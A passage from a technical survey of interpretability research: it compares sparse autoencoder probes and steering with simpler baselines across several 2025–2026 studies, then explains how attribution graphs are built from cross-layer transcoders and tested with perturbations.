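A dictionary could miss or mix up many of the model's features and still be useful. In 2025, several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues justify such tests in a 2025 Google DeepMind report by arguing that if autoencoders are ever going to help with ambitious goals like detecting deception, they should already let researchers do something new.

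### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tried to detect whether a user is asking a chat model for something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. They expected autoencoders to do well when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. They reasoned that a classifier that reads only a few latents would have to rely on central concepts such as danger or violence, while a dense probe (a linear probe that reads the whole activation) could also pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

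The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. A shifted test set of 3,850 prompts came from different collections and included harmless requests that look harmful. Both sets also contained jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and harmless questions about harmful text, such as how many words it has. The shifted set used kinds of jailbreaks and questions that did not appear in training.

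The classifiers use activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their score, the AUC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and about 0.999 on the shifted set.

No single latent could fit the training set well. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the shifted set. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

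To check whether 20 latents were too few, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's whole reconstruction, which draws on every active latent. On familiar kinds of prompts, this probe's AUC was only about 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activation. On the shifted set it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower when the autoencoder was trained further on chat data. An AUC of 0.999 means a probe misranks one pair of prompts in 1,000, and an AUC of 0.95 means it misranks one in 20. The autoencoder therefore seems to lose information that a probe needs on unfamiliar prompts.

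Smith and colleagues are unsure what the result implies about the latents. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a probe limited to 20 latents would do badly even with a perfect dictionary. The autoencoder may also have missed some of the relevant features or learned imprecise versions of them. Or it may have good latents for the accidental patterns too, so that training a sparse probe does not favor the right ones. They suspect a mixture of these. This experiment and negative results from other groups led the team to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

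### A test on 113 classification tasks

Detecting harmful intent might just be a task that suits autoencoders badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoder probes with baselines on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a tweet is happy. Each autoencoder probe is a logistic regression on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differs most between the two classes. The baselines are logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the original activation.

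With plenty of clean data, any reasonable classifier does well, so Kantamneni and colleagues also made the tasks harder in four ways:

- scarce data, with as few as two training examples;
- unbalanced classes, with one class making up as little as 5% of the examples;
- noisy labels, with up to half of them flipped at random;
- shifted test data, such as sentences translated into another language.

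A researcher who tries many dictionaries and reports the one with the best test score will overstate how good autoencoders are, because some will score well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagine a practitioner who, for each task, picks the method with the best validation score and uses it on the test data. They compare a practitioner who has only the baselines with one who also has autoencoder probes. Having the extra probes can make the results worse. Suppose an autoencoder probe beats the best baseline by 0.91 to 0.90 on the validation data but loses by 0.87 to 0.89 on the test data. The practitioner who has the probe will choose it and score 0.02 lower on the test data than the one who doesn't.

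With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. In the harder settings, the practitioner chose autoencoder probes for up to 40 tasks, but the average still did not improve. This comparison requires validation data that resemble the test data, so it does not suit tasks with noisy labels or shifted test data. For those, Kantamneni and colleagues compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

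A latent can detect a narrower concept than it appears to. One latent detected whether English sentences contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas most probes read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 of their tasks, autoencoder probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that could also use the whole prompt. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from reading more of the prompt.

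### AxBench: detection and steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts were the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each one should have had a matching latent. For each concept, a language model wrote examples with and without it, 144 for training and about 72 for testing. The test examples included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

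For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1) = 1.5$.

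The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning with LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Finetuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

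LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce it when added to the activations.

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, which is unsurprising because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Among the methods that add a direction to the activations, only ReFT-r1 came close to finetuning. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than latents. The difference of means did comparatively well at both detection and steering. *The Geometry of Truth* reported the same pattern for true and false statements.

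The last two rows show the effect of choosing latents by their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the latent that best separated the training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So for most concepts, the dictionary contained a latent that detected the concept fairly well, but selecting by published label gave a different one. The higher score was still barely better than the 0.914 of a classifier that only counted words, and choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

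Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' poor scores at least partly to the labels, because automatic labelling tends to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The autoencoders for the 2B model were also at a disadvantage because they were trained on the base version of the model but tested on the chat version.

### What the 2026 reply changed

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced labels written by a language model with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their own questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent was active, and treated the latent as predicting a tag if this share passed a threshold. They scored how well these predictions matched the real tags, penalising false alarms heavily.

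They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and only latents that did well on a quick estimate of steering ability, then took the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They steered by fixing the latent at a chosen strength on every token.

On Gemma 2 9B, the pairs from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model and latents scored 0.14 to 0.19. Prompting was still better. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and the published labels for those latents, the scores were about as low as the latent scores in AxBench, so the new selection of latents and labels explains most of the improvement.

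For example, with the "alcohol" latent switched on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This response scored 1.5. With the "China" latent on, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this response full marks for the concept but none for following the instruction, so its overall score was zero.

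The selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their published labels, so the procedure finds latents that are easier to steer with as well as improving the labels. Prompting scores also rose with the new tags, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many of the original labels. LoRA might also have scored higher with the new tags, but its scores come from AxBench's concepts and layers. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the gap between latents and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating, which depends most directly on the label.

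They also say they changed AxBench's method by choosing the steering strength separately for each latent, but Wu and colleagues had already chosen it separately for each concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried the procedure on another model, Llama 3.1 8B, they could not steer it well with publicly available autoencoders.

The reply therefore addresses a somewhat different question. AxBench started with a list of concepts and tested whether each method could produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched the dictionary for its best-understood latents and showed that these influence the output in line with their labels. This is good evidence that some latents have a causal role, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find a suitable latent. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and recommend it more for research than for products.

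### Locating a variable with and without supervision

Steering shows that a direction can push the output towards a topic. Distributed alignment search applies a stricter test by swapping one step of the model's computation and leaving the others alone. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses such swaps to compare supervised and unsupervised methods.

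One hypothesis is that a model answers multiple-choice questions by first working out the position of the correct option, then looking up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the answer is B, while the source question has options W to Z and the answer is Z. The model should answer D if the researcher copies only the position from source to base, and Z if the researcher copies only the letter.

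Unlike alignment search, autoencoders and principal components learn their units without any knowledge of the variable, so Mueller and colleagues train a mask on the swaps to select which units to copy, and do the same for the plain dimensions of the activation. Every method except copying the whole vector therefore learns what to copy, but only alignment search can also fit its units to the task.

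The table gives the percentage of successful swaps on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers.

| What the experimenter copies | Answer position, simple questions | Answer position, science questions | City's continent | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace (alignment search) | 77 | 76 | 75 | 57 |
| Selected plain dimensions | 63 | 63 | 66 | 53 |
| Selected principal components | 52 | 64 | 63 | 47 |
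| Selected latents | 51 | 54 | 64 | 49 |
| Whole vector | 44 | 43 | 48 | 49 |

The supervised method's win is unsurprising, so the comparison between latents and plain dimensions is more informative. Mueller and colleagues call these dimensions "neurons", but they are coordinates of vectors such as the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary. Latents still did no better than these coordinates, and they did clearly worse on some variables. This does not make the coordinates natural units, because a mask can combine many of them. But if latents matched the model's own variables, selecting a few latents should have been easier than assembling a variable from arbitrary coordinates.

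No method did well on one variable, the carried 1 when the model adds two-digit numbers. On Gemma the results were at chance. The model may not carry the 1 at all, or it may store it in a form that no linear method can find.

Later in 2025 the benchmark's organisers invited other teams to improve on these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team raised the score for a city's country on Llama 3.1 8B from 58 to 70 by adding nonlinear functions to alignment search. Citing Sutter and colleagues' result on flexible maps, they ask for more controls to confirm that the model itself uses the variables this method finds. The method with the best score on the benchmark may therefore not describe the model most faithfully.

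### Discovering concepts that nobody has named

All these tests begin with a concept or variable that somebody has already chosen. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders should be expected to lose to probes and prompting on such tests. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a probe on the activation has more information to use, and prompting is hard to beat at steering. But a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline has no concept to build a probe for. A probe trained to predict clicks would give a single direction with no explanation, while an autoencoder's dictionary gives thousands of candidate concepts to choose from.

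They describe an earlier study, led by Movva, that used autoencoders to generate such hypotheses. For headlines, the procedure is:

1. turn each headline into a vector with an embedding model and train an autoencoder on the vectors;
2. select the latents that predict how much attention the headlines got;
3. have a language model describe what activates each selected latent, which gives hypotheses such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

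The researcher can then mark which headlines fit the description and test the hypothesis without using the latent again. Faults such as absorption therefore matter less here than in detection. If a latent misses a third of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it misses them too. But the description may still be right, and the test can show if it is wrong.

The study compared this procedure with selecting embedding dimensions directly, prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic modeling and counting short phrases. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues, the autoencoder produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these baselines, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. This is the clearest case of autoencoders beating reasonable alternatives, though the people making the argument also developed the method. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured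 Data* (2025) describes further uses of autoencoders to generate social science hypotheses and proposes testing many hypotheses together.

Autoencoders can also aid discovery by exposing faults in datasets, though their advantage over baselines is smaller here. While preparing their experiment on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Removing the difference presumably helped the dense probe generalise, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, which had helped to clean the probe's data.

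Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults and checked whether simpler methods could find them too. In a dataset of human- and AI-written texts, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They ran an ordinary probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation.

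In a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent for ungrammatical text conflicted with many of the labels, often because the labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of the labels as wrong. Logistic regression also pointed to mislabelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the examples that the vote marked as mislabelled, perhaps because it hadn't been trained on the wrong labels.

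Kantamneni and colleagues concede that autoencoders still have two advantages for this kind of work. An autoencoder's ready-made labels save effort, and it can identify many separate patterns, while a probe identifies only the most relevant one.

Researchers have also used autoencoders to audit language models by looking for unexpected patterns in their answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) generated hypotheses about how models differ, including that Grok-4 asks users for further context more often than GPT-5 does. Peng, Movva and colleagues mention an autoencoder analysis of human ratings used to train chat models, which found that raters often preferred toxic answers. They report no comparison with simpler methods for this analysis, so those methods might have found the same pattern.

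Most of these discoveries are about texts, not about how a model computes. Smith and colleagues note that an autoencoder trained on one model can help debug data meant for another, since the properties of interest belong to the data. A latent can therefore be a good source of hypotheses without being one of the model's own units. To support the claim that latents are the model's own units, researchers would have to use them to explain how a model produced a particular output and then confirm the explanation by intervening.

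## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph shows how the units active on one prompt influence one another and the model's next token. The graph needs units to connect, so it is not an alternative to a dictionary. The units can be latents from a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, or the model's own neurons, which Arora and colleagues use.

The sparse feature circuit, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an important predecessor of the attribution graph and is built mainly from autoencoder latents. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), each latent in these circuits has a score for how much the model's performance would change if the latent were set to zero, and each edge has a score for one latent's direct effect on another. Measuring these effects by ablation takes a separate run of the model for every active latent, so Marks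 and colleagues estimated them from gradients, which is faster but less accurate.

### Getting past the MLP layer

Autoencoder latents are awkward to use as nodes because an autoencoder describes activations but not the computation that turns one activation into the next. Suppose a researcher has one autoencoder before an MLP layer and another after it, and wants to know how a latent for Polish surnames in the first affects a latent in the second. The effect passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. One neuron might compute $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, where $p$ is the strength of the surname latent and $q$ is the strength of another latent. When $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0$, the neuron is off, and a small increase in $p$ changes nothing. When $p = 0.5$ and $q = 1$, the same increase passes through in full. A connection measured on one prompt may therefore be quite different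 on another.

A transcoder gets around this by imitating the whole MLP layer. It has the same encoder, decoder and loss as a basic sparse autoencoder, except that it reads the layer's input and learns to match the layer's output. The nonlinear step happens inside the latents, so no neurons stand between a latent in one layer and a latent in the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) show in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that latent $i$ contributes

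$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the reading of latent $j$ in a later layer at the same token, where $f_i$ and $d_i$ are latent $i$'s strength and direction and $e_j$ is latent $j$'s list of encoder weights. Only the strength $f_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product comes from the transcoders' weights and stays the same for every text. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used transcoders in a similar way.

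The fixed part can be informative by itself. Dunefsky and colleagues took a latent in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The top tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", which suggests that the latent responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones. They also studied a latent in a later layer without looking at any text that activated it. They guessed from its connections that it responded to semicolons between citations, and the text that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

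It is unclear whether transcoders are also better dictionaries than sparse autoencoders. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random latents of each kind without knowing which was which, and found 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's interpretable. On three small models, transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as autoencoders at the same sparsity, although the learning rate suited transcoders. Later that year, Gemma Scope reported that transcoders did worse on Gemma 2. For building graphs, transcoders' fixed connections matter more than a small difference in dictionary quality.

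### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which imitates all of them together. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate output direction for the MLP layer there and for every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the strengths of that layer's latents and the reconstructed MLP output are

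$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The reconstruction at layer 5, for example, adds up contributions from the latents of layers 1 to 5. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|d_i^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

where $\|d_i^\ell\|$ is the combined length of a latent's output directions and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active latents. If the quantity in brackets doubles from 2 to 4, the penalty grows by only about $0.035\lambda$, whereas an L1 penalty on the same quantity would grow by $2\lambda$. Strong latents therefore suffer little shrinkage.

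The main benefit of writing to many layers is shorter graphs. The residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it, so a model has to keep amplifying information to preserve it. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every round of amplification can add another node. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen latents, while the CLT represented the same information with latents in layer 1 alone. For a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, though the CLT's shorter paths may skip steps that the model takes.

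CLTs take a lot of compute to train because of their extra output directions. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. They trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) study in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The table describes the largest CLT for each model.

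| Model | Latents in all layers | Average active per token (L0) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

### From a replacement model to a local one

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often this model's most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model. To leave out easy tokens, they used only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The replacement model built with the largest CLT matched in about 50% of these cases.

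Replacing every MLP layer at once is a harder test than replacing one. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its errors at earlier layers change the activations it receives at later ones, so errors can accumulate.

A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the full one in three ways:

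- It uses the attention patterns from the original model's run on the prompt. These patterns determine how much each head takes from each token.
- It also keeps the original normalisation factors, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream before each layer to control its size.
- It adds the CLT's error back in as a constant at every layer and token. If the MLP output is (3, 1) and the CLT gives (2.6, 1.2), the constant is (0.4, −0.2).

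The local replacement model is built to have exactly the same activations and output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Changing the activations may affect the two models differently, which is why researchers follow up with perturbation tests.

When attention and normalisation are held fixed, the latents' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. Everything between one latent and the next is linear, so the influence of one on the other is a single number.

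### Working out one node

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active latents at each token, the errors, and the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nobody knows what produced the error, so a path traced backwards ends if it reaches one. Latents that are inactive on the prompt are normally left out, even if they are inactive because another latent suppressed them.

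The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ is the source's strength times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_\ell\; e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder weights. The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up all the routes between them, both directly along the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads.

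Suppose the source is in layer 2 and the target is in layer 4, at the same token. If we ignore attention and normalisation, $J_\ell$ is the identity, so the weight $w$ is the sum of two dot products. If the source's directions for layers 2 and 3 have dot products of 0.2 and 0.1 with the target's encoder weights, then $w = 0.3$. If the source has strength 2.0, the edge is $2.0 \times 0.3 = 0.6$.

If the target's other incoming edges are 0.5 and −0.1, its total input is

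$$0.6 + 0.5 - 0.1 = 1.0$$

With a threshold of 0.8, the target is active. JumpReLU passes the total on unchanged, so the target's strength is 1.0, and the edges account for it exactly. But removing the source would lower the total to 0.4, below the threshold, so the target would lose all of its strength, not just 0.6. Removing the edge of 0.5 instead would also switch the target off. An edge therefore measures a contribution to the total, which often differs from the effect of ablating the source.

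If the source is at an earlier token, its influence has to travel through attention heads. A head that gives the source's token half of its attention passes on half as much influence as one that gives it all.

The software can find all the edges into a target with one backward pass through the model, the same operation that calculates gradients during training. The total computation grows with the number of active latents, and so with the length of the prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma 3 with images, reports 20 minutes on one H100 for a simple question about a picture.

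### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all possible paths. They take the absolute value of each edge, then scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. In the example, the edges of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1 become shares of 50%, 42% and 8%. If the target supplies 40% of the input to the predicted token, the source's influence along this path is 50% of 40%, or 20%.

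If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, $A^2$ contains the influence along paths of two steps, $A^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the predicted tokens and keeps the top ones, up to 80% of the total. It then repeats the calculation on what is left and keeps the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

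Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary, but others have largely kept them. The study of Gemma 3 uses the same two thresholds, and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses 80% and 95%.

### How a model writes "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the invented acronym with "DAG". Because "DAG" is a single token, one graph covers the whole answer.

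Pruned graphs can still have hundreds of nodes, many of which do similar things. For example, three latents are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters here, and all three latents have positive edges to the same later latents. The researchers group such latents by hand into supernodes. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough for every case.

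The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter:

- "Digital" leads to latents that promote a D in the first position.
- "Analytics" leads to a latent that promotes an A in the second.
- "Group" leads to latents that promote a G in the third.

These feed into latents that promote "DAG" as a whole, some of them through an intermediate group for "DA". Each group also has direct edges to the output. Other latents, which represent being inside an acronym or following an N at the start of one, also raise the score of "DAG".

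The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the prompt already contains its initial and the model has to continue from there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect that a graph with fixed attention cannot show.

### How much of the answer a graph covers

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents or tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

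Suppose every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error. The completeness score is 0.8 however long the chain is, but the replacement score falls from 0.64 for two steps to 0.41 for four, because some influence is lost at every step.

Ameisen and colleagues report the following scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

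| Units | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million latents | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, 10 million latents | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two methods explain almost the same share of each node's input, but the CLT graph traces much more of the answer back to the prompt. The chain suggests this is largely because the CLT graph's paths are shorter.

Pruning lowers the scores because the removed nodes count as errors. In the graph for another invented acronym, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. Keeping the usual 80% left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and keeping 70% left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. A graph small enough for a person to read therefore leaves out a considerable part of even the replacement model's computation.

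Later in 2025, a joint report by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compared several designs on GPT-2. CLTs generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though the gap was not dramatic. Adding a linear connection from a transcoder's input to its output reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score. In another test, further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

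### Connections across prompts

Each graph covers one prompt. Researchers can get a more general picture from the part of each weight that does not depend on the prompt. For a CLT, this part is the dot product of the target's encoder weights with the sum of the source's directions in the layers between them. But many pairs of latents have large weights by accident, because millions of latents share one residual stream. A large weight has no effect if the two latents are never active on the same text.

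Ameisen and colleagues filter out these accidental connections by multiplying each weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{st} \times \frac{\text{average of } a_s a_t}{\text{average of } a_t}$$

If the two latents are never active together, the corrected weight is zero. For a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the largest raw weights connected it to unrelated concepts, and far more of the top connections made sense after the correction. However, the correction also removes real inhibition, because a latent that always switches another one off is never active at the same time as it, so their connection also gets a score of zero.

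### Adding attention

Fixed attention patterns show which tokens the information came from, but not why the model attended to those tokens. For some prompts, that is the main thing to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it picked that word to copy.

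*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addresses this. A head decides how much attention to pay to a token by computing a score from two activations: the one at the current position, called the query, and the one at the token it might look at, called the key. If both activations are sums of latents, the score is a sum over pairs of latents:

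$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the strengths of the latents at the query and the key, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. A pair with strengths 2 and 1.5 and a weight of 0.4 adds 1.2 to the score. The largest terms show which pairs of latents contributed most to the head's attention from the query to the key.

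In the "Sally" example, the heads that copy the name attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. The second reason depends on an earlier step, in which other heads attend from first names to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." and mark the first "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt".

The method also revealed a mechanism that Kamath and colleagues had not expected. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond if the two concepts fit together and others if they clash, and the answer depends on which heads are active. The model does not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with yellow. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

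Using these results in a graph also requires knowing which heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge can cross many layers. If each layer has six heads, the information can pass through any one of them or go straight on, so ten layers allow $7^{10}$ combinations, or about 280 million. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the edges then pass through the MLP's neurons again and lose the linearity that transcoders provided. A head's attention to a token also depends on how that token's score compares with the scores of all the others, and there is still no automatic way to find the important cases where a low score reduced that attention.

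Another approach replaces the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a replacement layer with many more heads than the original, only a few of which are active on each token. Each head writes along a single direction, so it works much like a transcoder latent that can read from other tokens. In 2026 the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined these layers with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Their graphs have nodes for both kinds of units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users see which pairs of latents led an attention unit to attend to a token.

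*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for what queries and keys have in common without training any autoencoders or probes. Researchers can also change the model itself. The work on sparse post-training trains a model further until its attention is sparse, but the graphs in this work still hold the attention patterns fixed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, also holds them fixed and leaves for future work the question of why the model attends where it does.

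## Whether attribution graphs describe what the model computes

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which is constructed so that it matches the original model exactly on the graph's prompt, even if the transcoder is badly trained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the two models behave identically only on the given input.

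Different computations can give the same output for one input. Doubling and squaring both turn 2 into 4, but doubling turns 3 into 6 and squaring turns it into 9. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes this point about circuits, the parts of a model that researchers pick out to explain a behaviour. To test a graph, researchers therefore have to change something inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

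### Anthropic's perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the latents downstream of it changed. They compared these changes with the ablated latent's influence in the graph, summed over all paths. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.72. A latent with a large influence in the graph therefore usually had a large effect in the model. However, the comparison ignores signs, so it does not test whether the graph correctly shows if one latent promotes or suppresses another. *DifFRACT* reports comparable agreement in a similar test on an image generator.

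Part of this agreement is guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows latent A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. The experimenters switch A off with attention held fixed, as it is in the graph, so B's input falls by almost exactly the amount shown on the edge from A to B, even if the model doesn't use B. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, only the effects on C and on the word really test the graph.

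They also perturbed the 18-layer research model and its local replacement model in the same way at one token, then compared how the activations changed. This broader test comes closer to the standard in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), that a change to the replacement model should have the same effect as the same change to the original. One layer later, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37°), and the squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the original model's change.

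These errors compounded over the following layers. The direction of the predicted effect became gradually less accurate, and its size could be completely wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors cause the errors in size. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar problems. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to a latent's effect over the next few layers but a much worse one many layers later, although researchers mostly use graphs to explain the final output.

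### Replacing Texas with California

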